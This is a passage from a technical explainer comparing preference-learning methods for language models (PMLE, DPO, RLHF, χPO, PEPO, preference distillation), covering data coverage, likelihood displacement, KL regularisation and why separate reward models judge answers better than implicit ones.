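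The result of Nash learning can also change abruptly. For the two groups, it gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15, so the output is usually b, the compromise. If the share of people who prefer b to c falls from 51% to 49%, a majority prefers c in each pairing, and Nash learning gives c every time. The same change raises the probability of c under PMLE with γ = 1 only from 0.35 to 0.36.

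## What happens to responses the data rarely or never compare?

Annotators judge only responses that the sampling model generates. Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy class contains the target, the preference data therefore contain little or no information about other responses that a fitted policy can produce. The fit's accuracy on these responses depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the sampling model's responses include those that matter. Where coverage fails, training can move probability onto responses that nobody has judged.

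### The coverage coefficient

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a and b. The target model gives each with probability 0.5, but the sampling model μ gives b with probability 0.01. Both responses in a pair come from μ, so only about 2% of pairs compare a with b. The rest compare a response with itself.

Now suppose a fitted policy overstates the log-odds of b by 1, so that it gives b 73% of the time instead of 50%. With γ = 1, it also predicts that people prefer b 73% of the time, when they are indifferent. This raises the expected loss by 0.12 on each comparison of a with b, but by only 0.0024 on average over all pairs. The policy's forward KL from the target is 0.12, about fifty times the increase in the average loss.

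The coverage coefficient measures the same effect with squared errors. Subtracting the average error in log-probability over μ's responses leaves an error of 0.99 for b and −0.01 for a. The mean squared error is 0.0099 on μ's responses and 0.49 on the target's responses, a ratio of 49.5. The coefficient C_Π in *Beyond RLHF* is the smallest number that bounds this ratio for every candidate policy. If μ gave both responses equally often, C_Π would be 1. A developer needs about 800 pairs from the balanced sampling model to estimate the log-odds with a standard error of 0.1, and about 20,000 from the lopsided one.

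C_Π never exceeds the largest value of π*(a|x)/μ(a|x), as Agarwal and colleagues note for the same coefficient. The target π* is the only policy in the class that this bound depends on, so the PMLE theorem does not need data that cover every policy in the class. Covering the target is still demanding, because the theorem's boundedness assumption implies that the target gives every response some probability. If μ gives even one response zero probability, the largest ratio is infinite, and C_Π can stay finite only if the candidate policies' parameters tie that response to responses that annotators did compare.

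*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a tie. Three responses have scores that are linear in two features, and the second response's features are the average of the other two's, so its score is halfway between theirs. Suppose annotators compare only the first two responses and prefer the second at odds of 2.7 to 1 (a score difference of 1). Every model that fits these choices predicts the same odds for the third over the second, and PMLE with γ = 1 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If μ produces the first two equally often, C_Π is only about 6, although μ never produces the third. (The paper's numbers make the third response the worst of the three, apparently because its two reward weights are swapped.) The prediction about the third response is right only if the true scores are linear in the features.

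Analyses that bound the shortfall in expected reward often need much broader coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy π by

C(π) = E[π(a|x)/μ(a|x)],

where the expectation runs over the responses of π. In the two-response example, C is about 1 for the policy that always gives a and 100 for the policy that always gives b. If b's few comparisons go its way by chance, a method that maximises estimated reward may choose the second policy. Its guarantee therefore has to use the largest C in the whole class, here 100, even when always giving a is best. This is *all-policy* coverage. A guarantee with *single-policy* coverage uses only the C of the policy one wants to compete with.

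### Both responses can become less probable

The PMLE loss on a pair depends on the two responses' probabilities only through their ratio. Suppose a policy assigns probability 0.30 to the chosen response, 0.20 to the rejected one, and 0.50 to a third response. With γ = 1, its loss is 0.51. A policy that assigns them 0.03, 0.005 and 0.965 has a loss of only 0.15, even though nine tenths of the chosen response's probability has moved to the third response, which is not in the pair. DPO has the same limitation, since the reference model's probabilities are fixed during training.

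Several researchers noticed in 2024 that the probability of preferred responses often falls in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they reproduced it even when training models with DPO on one prompt with single-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs, while harmless variants such as the lower-case "yes" became more likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that became more likely included "Yes", the opposite answer.

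In their explanation, the model scores each token by taking the inner product of a vector for the text so far and a vector for the token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels in the subtraction, and what remains may point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

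A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one coordinate of the token vectors expresses agreement, with values of 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never", and that the model starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10. Raising this coordinate of the text vector by 1 adds 2 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 2 from that of "No" and 3 from that of "Never". The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 8.5 to 23, so the loss falls. But the probability of "No" drops to 0.24 and that of "Yes" rises to 0.75. The loss does not penalize this error because the data never compare "Yes" with "No".

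Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using preference pairs in which the chosen response was a refusal. The model's refusal rate on unsafe test requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They scored each pair by the similarity of the model's internal vectors for its two responses, and found that pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. Removing those pairs prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised loss that raises the probability of the chosen responses. Their analysis covers any smooth, convex loss on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, which includes PMLE without a penalty.

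Sometimes we want the probabilities of the compared responses to fall. In the example with linear scores, the first two responses fall from one third each to 0.09 and 0.24 if the policy starts out uniform, because an unseen response is better than both. Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, where annotators compared only the first 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the preferred responses less probable and the best response, which was not in the data, more probable. They then gave 500 responses separate parameters, so that comparisons of one response carried no information about another. DPO still moved probability onto the half that annotators had never seen, but without regard to which of those responses were better.

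### When every label points the same way

Suppose annotators compare a with b only once and choose a. The PMLE loss is

ln(1 + [π(b|x)/π(a|x)]^γ).

The loss shrinks towards zero as b becomes less probable relative to a, but never reaches zero while b has any probability, so it has no finite minimiser. With γ = 1, a policy that gives a 90% of the time and b 10% has a loss of 0.105. A policy that gives a once in a million answers and b once in a trillion, and otherwise writes some unrelated response c, has a far lower loss of 0.000001.

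Adding more responses does not necessarily make the best-fitting scores finite. Finite scores exist only if, however we divide the compared responses into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. In the most extreme failure of this condition, the data are *separable*, meaning that some set of scores ranks every chosen response above the rejected one. Because alignment datasets usually compare each response only once, a model flexible enough to fit each prompt separately can always produce such scores. Collecting repeated judgements solves the problem only slowly. Even if people prefer a to b only 80% of the time, five annotators will all choose a about a third of the time.

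Azar, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if response a always beats response b, the DPO optimum never produces b, whatever the value of β. β is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, but it has no effect on that pair. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that DPO can converge to a degenerate distribution. The PMLE theorem's boundedness assumption rules out infinite ratios, but for 53-token summaries it still has to allow ratios of e⁵⁶⁸.

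Azar and colleagues proposed IPO, the squared loss that made training more stable in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. IPO sets a fixed target for the gap between the two responses, which gives the pair a finite optimum. But like DPO, it constrains only the gap, so both responses can still lose probability. Razin and colleagues observed similar displacement with IPO and DPO.

### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

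RLHF and DPO have the same optimum when the data determine every score. Song and colleagues show that the two methods can behave very differently when the data leave some scores undetermined. They assume that the reference model also generates the responses that annotators compare, so μ = π₀.

In their counterexample, the reference model gives two responses and never gives a third. Suppose it gives each of the first two half the time, people are indifferent between them, and β = 0.1. The RLHF optimum is then the reference model. Another policy gives the first two responses with probability 0.452 each and the third with probability 0.095. Its implicit rewards for the first two are both −0.01, an error of only 0.01, and their difference is exactly right, so the policy has the lowest possible DPO loss. But because it sometimes gives the third response, its KL divergence from the reference model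 is infinite, and its value under the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

This cannot happen in RLHF if the reward model's outputs are bounded. With rewards between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy's KL from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. For DPO, the shortfall in the RLHF objective is at most of order C_global √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses, and C_global bounds π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) for every policy π. The bound for RLHF has the same form, with the reward model's error in place of the implicit reward's, but its coefficient C_local covers only policies within a KL distance of 2R′/β from the reference model. The counterexample shows that global coverage is also necessary for DPO.

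A real language model gives every string some probability, so the divergence would be huge rather than infinite. If the reference model assigns the third response probability e^(−500), the policy in the counterexample has a KL of about 47 and loses 4.7 on the RLHF objective because of reward errors of 0.01. C_local can also be large, since a policy with a modest average KL may still produce a few responses exponentially more often than the reference model does.

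The comparison assumes that RLHF's rewards are bounded, which developers can enforce by clipping them, but puts no limit on DPO's implicit rewards, which reach about 50 for the third response in the last calculation. Song and colleagues point out that DPO would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if one first removed every policy with a KL above 2R′/β. RLHF's guarantee in this argument comes from its control of the KL, which DPO could in principle have too.

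### A KL penalty needs fresh samples

The penalty KL(π ‖ π₀) is an average over responses sampled from the policy π. A fixed dataset cannot supply these responses, because π changes throughout training and the most concerning responses are missing from the data. The developer therefore has to generate new text from the current policy, although nobody has to label it. The opposite divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), needs only responses from the reference model π₀, which the developer can collect in advance. It is a weaker safeguard, because it stays small even when a policy moves half its probability onto nonsense.

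Song and colleagues added the penalty to DPO to create Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). On Reddit summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO cut the KL from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%. The KL also grew less when training continued for five passes over the data. The developer chooses the penalty's weight without knowing R′, so the guarantee for a strict KL limit applies to HyPO only if that weight happens to enforce the right limit.

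PMLE with its penalty has the same structure, so it was not a purely offline method when trained on summaries. *Beyond RLHF* reports that with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the PMLE policy ended with a KL of 31 from the reference model, against 64 for DPO. With the larger model, the figures were 24 and 54. Yun and colleagues attribute the lower KL to the penalty's use of fresh samples. That explanation is doubtful because they gave the penalty a weight of only 0.00001, so a KL of 64 would add 0.0006 to an objective whose preference loss is around 0.69 at the start of training. Other differences between the two losses probably matter more.

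They also argue that the penalty avoids DPO's degenerate solutions. If its weight is large enough, the penalty does discourage the policy from moving probability onto text that has no probability under the reference model. But it may not stop the rejected response from vanishing, since removing a response entirely adds only a finite amount of KL. For example, the reference model might give responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the data might contain a single choice of a over b. With the summarisation settings, γ = 0.01 and β = 0.00001, the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.14, 0 and 0.86. It removes b and keeps the reference model's ratio between a and c, so c gains most of b's probability even though it was never compared with anything.

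### Chi-squared regularisation

In reinforcement learning theory, a general remedy for poor coverage is *pessimism*. One version is the margin for uncertainty that Zhu and colleagues subtract from each score, so that an option with little data needs a very high estimated score to be chosen. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses pessimism to compete with any policy the data cover, even if they don't cover the others. However, according to Song and colleagues, its algorithm is computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

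Huang and colleagues obtain pessimism by changing the penalty. They argue that the KL penalty, which grows only with the logarithm of π/π₀, grows too slowly to reflect how unreliable reward estimates become on rare responses. They add a *chi-squared* penalty, which is proportional to the average of π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) over the policy's responses. When the reference model generates the data, this average is exactly the coverage measure C(π), so the penalty increases as the policy moves away from responses with reliable reward estimates.

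A reference model might give response a with probability 0.99 and response b with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 0, but b is so rare in the data that the reward model wrongly gives it a score of 1. RLHF with only a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 raises the probability of b to 0.60, and the true expected reward falls from about 0.50 to 0.20. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same weight limits the probability of b to 0.044 and keeps the expected reward at 0.48. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the KL penalty alone lets a response become up to about e^(R_max/β) times as probable as under the reference model, while the combined penalty limits this factor to roughly 1 + R_max/β.

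The combined penalty leads to a loss almost identical to DPO's. The derivation repeats DPO's steps and replaces each ln(π/π₀) with

π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀),

and the algorithm, χPO, also clips the difference between the two responses' terms. For any comparison policy π_c, its shortfall in expected reward is at most of order

V e^(2R_max) √(C(π_c) ln(|Π|/δ)/n),

where V bounds the differences between implicit rewards. The bound thus needs coverage of π_c alone, where DPO's guarantee needs coverage of every policy. To get it, the developer has to set β using C(π_c). Without that knowledge, C(π_c) replaces its square root in the bound.

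The result still assumes that the policy class contains the optimum for the new penalty, that the Bradley–Terry model holds, and that the annotated responses come from π₀. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any method if preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model and the goal is a Nash equilibrium. They also examine a popular alternative that combines DPO with a supervised loss on the reference model's responses. Its known guarantees require a *convex* policy class, one in which averaging the probabilities of any two policies gives another policy in the class. Networks with a fixed architecture generally lack this property, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantees fail without it.

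### Pessimism without knowing the sampling model

The preference dataset UltraFeedback contains answers from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and nobody outside the companies concerned can compute how probable those answers were. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) therefore measure uncertainty by how much separately trained policies disagree. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into L separate parts and trains one policy on each. The training loss is DPO's with a shift that makes the estimates of reward gaps more conservative, especially for pairs with few comparisons.

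PEPO then combines the policies by taking, for each response, the lowest probability that any of them gives it, after an adjustment for each policy's overall level. Ignoring the adjustment, suppose one policy gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minima are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. Response c gets little probability because only one policy rates it highly. Computing the rescaling factor is infeasible for long texts, but one can still sample from the combined policy by drawing responses from the first policy until one is accepted. Each draw is accepted with probability equal to the minimum divided by the first policy's own probability. In the example, 70% of draws are accepted, and sampling takes longer the more the policies disagree.

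The guarantee again requires coverage only of the comparison policy, this time without knowledge of μ or of the coverage coefficient. It applies to the *tabular* setting, in which every prompt and response has its own parameter. With |X| prompts and |A| responses, the shortfall in the RLHF objective is at most of order

√(C(π_c) e^(R_max) |X| |A|² ln(1/δ)/n),

up to logarithmic factors. A second bound shrinks as 1/(βn), which is faster when β is large, but it depends on the largest ratio π_c/μ instead of the average.

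For text, the factor |A|² makes these bounds vacuous. There are about e⁵⁷³ strings of 53 tokens, and the theorem would require more than 4,000 separate policies even for one prompt. The experiments used a handful, so the theorem cannot explain their promising results. Adding policies did not always help, since each then has less data. With two or three policies, PEPO's answers beat those of the starting model 76% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87% for Mistral-7B, compared with 71% and 83% for χPO. DPO's win rate rose and then fell during training, while PEPO's levelled off.

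| Remedy | What the data must cover | Main assumption that remains | How the bound shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL limit, enforced with fresh samples | Every policy near the reference model | Rewards are bounded | √ε, or 1/√n if the squared reward error ε shrinks as 1/n |
| χPO | The comparison policy | The annotated responses come from π₀ | 1/√n |
| PEPO | The comparison policy | Every response has its own parameter | 1/√n, or 1/(βn) |

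Barla and colleagues leave open whether any method like DPO can handle an unknown sampling model and a general policy class together.

All three guarantees concern reward, so they do not carry over to PMLE's goal of matching the target distribution. Yun and colleagues suggest that pessimism might improve the coverage term in their theorem, but pessimism can conflict with that goal. A pessimistic method guards against overrated responses by holding down those that are rare in the data, including good ones. If the target gives such a response half the time and the fitted policy gives it 4.4% of the time, as in the chi-squared example, the forward KL is 0.89.

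## Do methods with a separate reward model perform better, and why?

In the summarisation experiments of *Beyond RLHF*, methods that fit a separate reward model beat PMLE and DPO by about 25 percentage points. Results on general chat are mixed. The advantage on summaries is puzzling because a reward model fitted to the same comparisons adds no information about people's preferences. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which conflict.

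### Preference distillation

RLHF and the reverse-KL method use a reward model as the score for reinforcement learning. *Preference distillation*, a third method from Yun and colleagues, uses it to replace the annotators' yes-or-no choices with probabilities. The developer first fits a reward model r̂ with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For each pair of responses, the reward model then predicts how often people would prefer a to b:

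p̂ = σ(r̂(x,a) − r̂(x,b)).

As in PMLE, the policy implies a probability that a is preferred to b, p_π = σ(γ ln[π(a|x)/π(b|x)]). Training minimises KL(p̂ ‖ p_π), the divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities p̂ and p_π, averaged over pairs.

The soft label p̂ matters most when annotators judge each pair only once, because PMLE then pushes up the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one without limit. A reward model that has learned from similar pairs might estimate a 0.8 probability that a is preferred to b, and the distillation loss is lowest when the policy also predicts 0.8. But the distillation loss, like PMLE's, depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so both responses can still become less likely while text outside the pair becomes more likely.

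Yun and colleagues compare distillation with REBEL, a 2024 method that penalises the squared gap between the policy's log-odds, measured relative to the reference model, and a multiple of the reward difference. Fisch and colleagues use a similar squared loss on a fixed set of pairs. Distillation's KL loss weighs errors differently from a squared loss. If the reward model's score difference is 1 and the policy's is 0, the KL loss is 0.111. If the differences are 6 and 5, it is 0.0018, because both imply near-certain preferences. A squared loss is the same in both cases. Yun and colleagues prefer the KL loss because it follows from the likelihood. However, it barely corrects errors in lopsided preferences, which is also where PMLE's error bound gains an exponential factor.

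### Comparing the error bounds

*Beyond RLHF* gives a bound on the forward KL from the target for each method. Let ℛ be the class of reward models. Each reward model r in ℛ induces a policy proportional to exp(r/γ), and C_ℛ is the coverage coefficient for these induced policies alone. Leaving out δ and constants that depend on the range of log-probabilities, the bounds are

- PMLE: C_Π ln|Π| / (γ²n)
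- Distillation on the annotated responses: the same as PMLE
- Distillation on the reference model's responses: (C₀ ln|Π| + C_ℛ ln|ℛ|) / (γ²n)
- Reverse KL: ln|Π|/n + C_ℛ ln|ℛ| / (γ²n)

C₀ describes how well the reference model's responses cover the target's.

Suppose, for illustration, that ln|Π| = 1,000, ln|ℛ| = 100, C_Π = 50, C₀ = C_ℛ = 10 and γ = 0.5. The bound is then 200,000/n for PMLE, 44,000/n for distillation on the reference model's responses and 5,000/n for reverse KL. Reverse KL has the smallest bound because it doesn't multiply ln|Π| by a coverage coefficient. The policy generates its own responses during reinforcement learning, so the sampling model's coverage matters only for fitting the reward model.

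The proof suggests another advantage that the paper does not discuss. The term ln|Π|/n comes from the second stage, which uses prompts but no human choices, since those are needed only to fit the reward model. If the developer trains on N independent prompts instead of n, the same argument gives ln|Π|/N, so adding unlabelled prompts can shrink this term.

These bounds rest on strong conditions. Yun and colleagues assume that Π contains every policy induced by a reward model in ℛ. Their proofs for the reward-model methods also require the target to be one of these induced policies, although the theorems do not state this. If the target is one of them, a developer who knew the class of induced policies could run PMLE on it and get the bound C_ℛ ln|ℛ| / (γ²n) without a second stage. The benefit therefore comes from having a small class that contains the target, and the reward model is a practical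 way to search that class.

The proofs also assume exact optimisation. For reverse KL, the final policy must match the induced policy perfectly on every training prompt, over all possible responses, which reinforcement learning on a real language model does not achieve.

The smaller bound does not confirm that RLHF outperforms DPO, although Yun and colleagues present it as the first theoretical confirmation of this. The methods they analyse differ from RLHF and DPO. Also, an upper bound only limits how large a method's error can be, and PMLE's error may be much smaller than its bound. To prove an advantage, they would need a case in which PMLE must have a larger error than reverse KL achieves.

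### Results on summaries and chat

For the summarisation experiments, Yun and colleagues trained Pythia models on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 compared about 600 of each model's summaries with summaries written by people. The table gives the percentage of model summaries that GPT-4 preferred, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Separate reward model | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
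| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | No | 47.3 | 55.6 |
| PMLE | No | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| REBEL | Yes | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| Preference distillation | Yes | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| RLHF | Yes | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| Reverse KL | Yes | 73.0 | 84.0 |

Each of the paper's methods beats the most similar established method, but only by one to three percentage points. A win rate measured on 600 summaries has a standard error of up to two points. The gap of more than 20 points between methods with and without a separate reward model is far too large to be due to chance.

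The difference in performance has other possible causes. On the same four graphics processors, DPO took about 3 hours and PMLE about 6, while each of the reward-model methods took about two and a half days. The reward-model methods also trained on new responses from the current policy and made about 8.5 passes over the data, against one pass for PMLE and DPO. The distillation run used new responses as well, although the theorem concerns a fixed set of pairs. The final sampling temperature was 0.7 for the reward-model methods and 0.1 for PMLE and DPO.

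The comparison between PMLE and DPO is also hard to interpret. PMLE generated fresh samples for its KL penalty, and it used batches eight times as large as DPO's and a third of the learning rate. With the smaller model, PMLE's summaries had the higher win rate but scored lower than DPO's on the trained reward model (2.38 against 2.66).

For general chat, Yun and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested it on three benchmarks that use a language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena Hard uses difficult prompts, and MT-Bench rates answers out of ten.

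| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Arena Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 29.6 | 28.7 | 26.8 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 8.32 |
| PMLE | 53.2 | 50.4 | 46.5 | 8.30 |
| REBEL | 52.0 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 8.17 |
| Preference distillation | 54.5 | 46.9 | 41.9 | 8.18 |

PMLE beats DPO by 8.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, its best result in the paper, but the two are level on MT-Bench. The advantage of reward models mostly disappears here, as distillation beats PMLE by about one point on one measure and trails it on the other three. The reward model was ArmoRM, an existing public model, so the experiment does not show what a second stage adds when both stages use the same comparisons. The paper does not report how much results vary between runs, and it does not test RLHF or reverse KL on chat.

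None of these results tests PMLE's assumption that people's choices reflect response probabilities under an ideal model. Nobody knows that model for summaries or chat, so we cannot use a win rate to measure how close a policy is to it. A judge that sees one response per prompt also cannot tell whether the policy gives each response at the right rate. PMLE could beat DPO even if people's choices were unrelated to the ideal model's probabilities.

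### When a second stage changes nothing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the detour through a reward model can be pointless. Suppose the reward models can express exactly the scores γ ln π for policies π in the class. If PMLE selects π̂, the best-fitting reward model is then γ ln π̂. The second stage of the reverse-KL method, without a penalty for leaving the reference model, maximises

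E[γ ln π̂(a|x)] + γ H(π) = −γ KL(π ‖ π̂),

where the expectation runs over responses from π. This is largest when π = π̂, so reinforcement learning returns the policy that PMLE had already found. The result holds for any dataset, however small or badly chosen, as long as both methods optimise exactly. (Swamy and colleagues take γ = 1.) They prove a similar result for RLHF and DPO, with the extra assumption that the best policy overall lies in the class.

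This case also shows that a difference between upper bounds need not reflect a difference in performance. With the made-up numbers from before and a reward class as rich as the policy class, the bound is 200,000/n for PMLE and 201,000/n for reverse KL, yet both methods produce the same policy.

In practice the methods differ even when the setup comes close to these conditions. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the same summarisation task, using DPO throughout. Offline DPO used the human comparisons directly. For online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same human comparisons and had only one extra layer.

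With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO won more often than offline DPO, and its lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of preference data. This gap is less than half the one in *Beyond RLHF*. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO carefully and report much higher scores for it than earlier work did, so weak tuning may explain part of the larger gap in *Beyond RLHF*, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

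They then tested several explanations:

- **More training.** Online DPO kept its advantage when both versions took the same number of training steps.
- **Better control of the distance from the reference model.** Both versions used the same form of regularisation. Adding a KL penalty to DPO also fails to close the gap in other studies.
- **More samples make optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly changed its win rate.
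- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** Online training still improved a DPO policy when all the original comparisons came from a single model.

More prompts shrink the term ln|Π|/N in the reverse-KL bound. If the bound describes online DPO at all, the result on extra prompts implies that this term was probably not what limited performance here.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

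Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, the *generation–verification gap*. For many tasks, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the correct turn at every junction.

If good reward functions are simple, a reward model may find one with relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO and PMLE search all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method is equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set, provided that reinforcement learning optimizes the learned reward exactly. The same idea appears in the reverse-KL bound, where a simple reward class has a small ln|ℛ|.

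But a reward model usually has nearly as many parameters as the policy, so the class of reward models is not small by parameter count. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. For summaries, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several candidates almost as well as one of equal size, and that a much larger one did no better. This fits the claim that judging summaries is easy, although noisy labels could also explain why the larger model did not improve.

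Their two most direct tests try to remove the gap in difficulty between generating and judging. In the first, the policy writes two-word summaries, so generating is hardly harder than judging. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. In the second, the reward is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A reward model would have to know the human summary to judge perfectly, and knowing it would also make generating trivial. Online DPO did not improve results in this test, while a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

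Both results match the prediction, but each test changes more than one thing. Comparisons cover the possible two-word summaries much more densely than full-length ones, so a policy depends less on judgements about unfamiliar text. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the human summary, so it may be too inaccurate to help. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough data. Swamy and colleagues observed a constant gap and suggest that the dataset is still far too small, which is possible but hard to check.

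The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with an assumption behind the bounds it is supposed to explain. For example, a *Hamiltonian cycle* is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every network. A reward model that recognises such routes induces, for small enough γ, a policy that almost always writes one. Yun and colleagues assume that this policy lies in Π. Unless a fast method for finding routes exists, no language model of practical size could be such a policy for large networks. The assumption is therefore least plausible where judging is easiest compared with generating.

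### Why policies make poor judges

Separate reward models predict preferences better even before the second stage of training begins. Swamy and colleagues compared three scoring models trained on the same summaries: a separate reward model, a policy scored by its log-probabilities as in PMLE, and a policy scored relative to the reference model as in DPO. On held-out comparisons, the separate reward model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best summary from a large set. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generation.

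Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute that explanation. They prove that a policy can rank answers perfectly and still almost never generate a correct one. For example, suppose the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts. If training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 20,000, DPO's implicit reward can rank all of them above the incorrect ones, but the trained policy still produces a correct answer only once in 50 million attempts.

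The argument extends to PMLE, which is DPO with a uniform reference model. In a network of 20 points with one Hamiltonian cycle, the points can be ordered in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. Only 40 of these orderings trace the cycle, one for each starting point and direction. A PMLE policy that made each of the 40 about 22,000 times as probable as each wrong ordering would rank every correct ordering above every wrong one. But when it generated an ordering, it would produce a correct one only about once in three trillion attempts.

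Razin and colleagues tested the claim by training Pythia-1B to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles from other orderings. On new graphs, the implicit reward model was right 99.3% of the time and the separate reward model 98.0%, but the policy that defines the implicit model generated no correct cycles. A policy can therefore judge answers well without learning to generate them. This finding does not contradict the rest of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, since it also shows that a model that judges well may need further training before it can write good answers.

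Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the policy's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from a response's embedding, which reflects much of the meaning, so training that raises the score of one answer also raises the scores of answers with similar embeddings. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, and making one wording more probable can make other wordings of the same answer less probable.

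The effect is easiest to see with one-word answers when training adjusts only the model's output layer. Teaching the model to prefer "yes" to "no" then changes only the vectors for those two words. The relative scores of two words absent from the training data, such as "agreed" and "never", do not change. DPO's implicit reward starts at zero for every response, so these two words remain tied, and Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on them stays at exactly 50%. By the same reasoning, PMLE would keep whatever preference between the two words the starting model had. A separate reward model can rank them correctly if their embeddings resemble those of "yes" and "no".

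With longer answers, training can make the implicit reward worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one phrase lowers that of other phrases that fit the same place, and lowering it does the opposite, so paraphrases of the chosen answers become less likely and paraphrases of the rejected ones more likely.

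The result was similar but milder on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Separate reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones, both on the ordinary test set and after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not focus on, implicit reward models did as well or better. This supports the explanation based on wording, because if implicit reward models were generally worse at judging answers, they should have done worse on mathematics and code too.

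### A study with known preferences

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, replaced people, whose true preferences are unknown, with a large "golden" reward model trained from Mistral-7B. They used it to relabel a public dataset of conversations according to the Bradley–Terry model, so the true probability of every preference was known. They later used it to score the trained policies, which were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

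An explicit preference model (a separate reward model built on the same Pythia network) predicted the true probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. It was also better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 candidate answers. The setup may favour it somewhat, since the golden model is also a separate reward model.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the size of the two model classes. Their error bound, like the one for PMLE, grows with the logarithm of the class size, and they argue that the implicit class is larger. For Pythia 1.4B, the output layer that predicts tokens has about 103 million parameters, while the reward model's has about 2,000. But the rest of the network is identical, so the reward model has only about 7% fewer parameters overall.

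In a more informative experiment, they assigned the winner of each training pair at random and trained both kinds of model for three passes. The implicit model memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's loss stayed near the level of guessing. A network with more than a billion parameters could surely memorise these labels eventually, so the test measures how readily each model memorises, not what it can represent. The result fits the account of Razin and colleagues, because exact tokens make individual answers easy to recognise.

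Zhang and colleagues then combined soft labels with DPO in a method they call DP3O. Its loss is

α × (DPO loss) + (1 − α) × (distillation loss),

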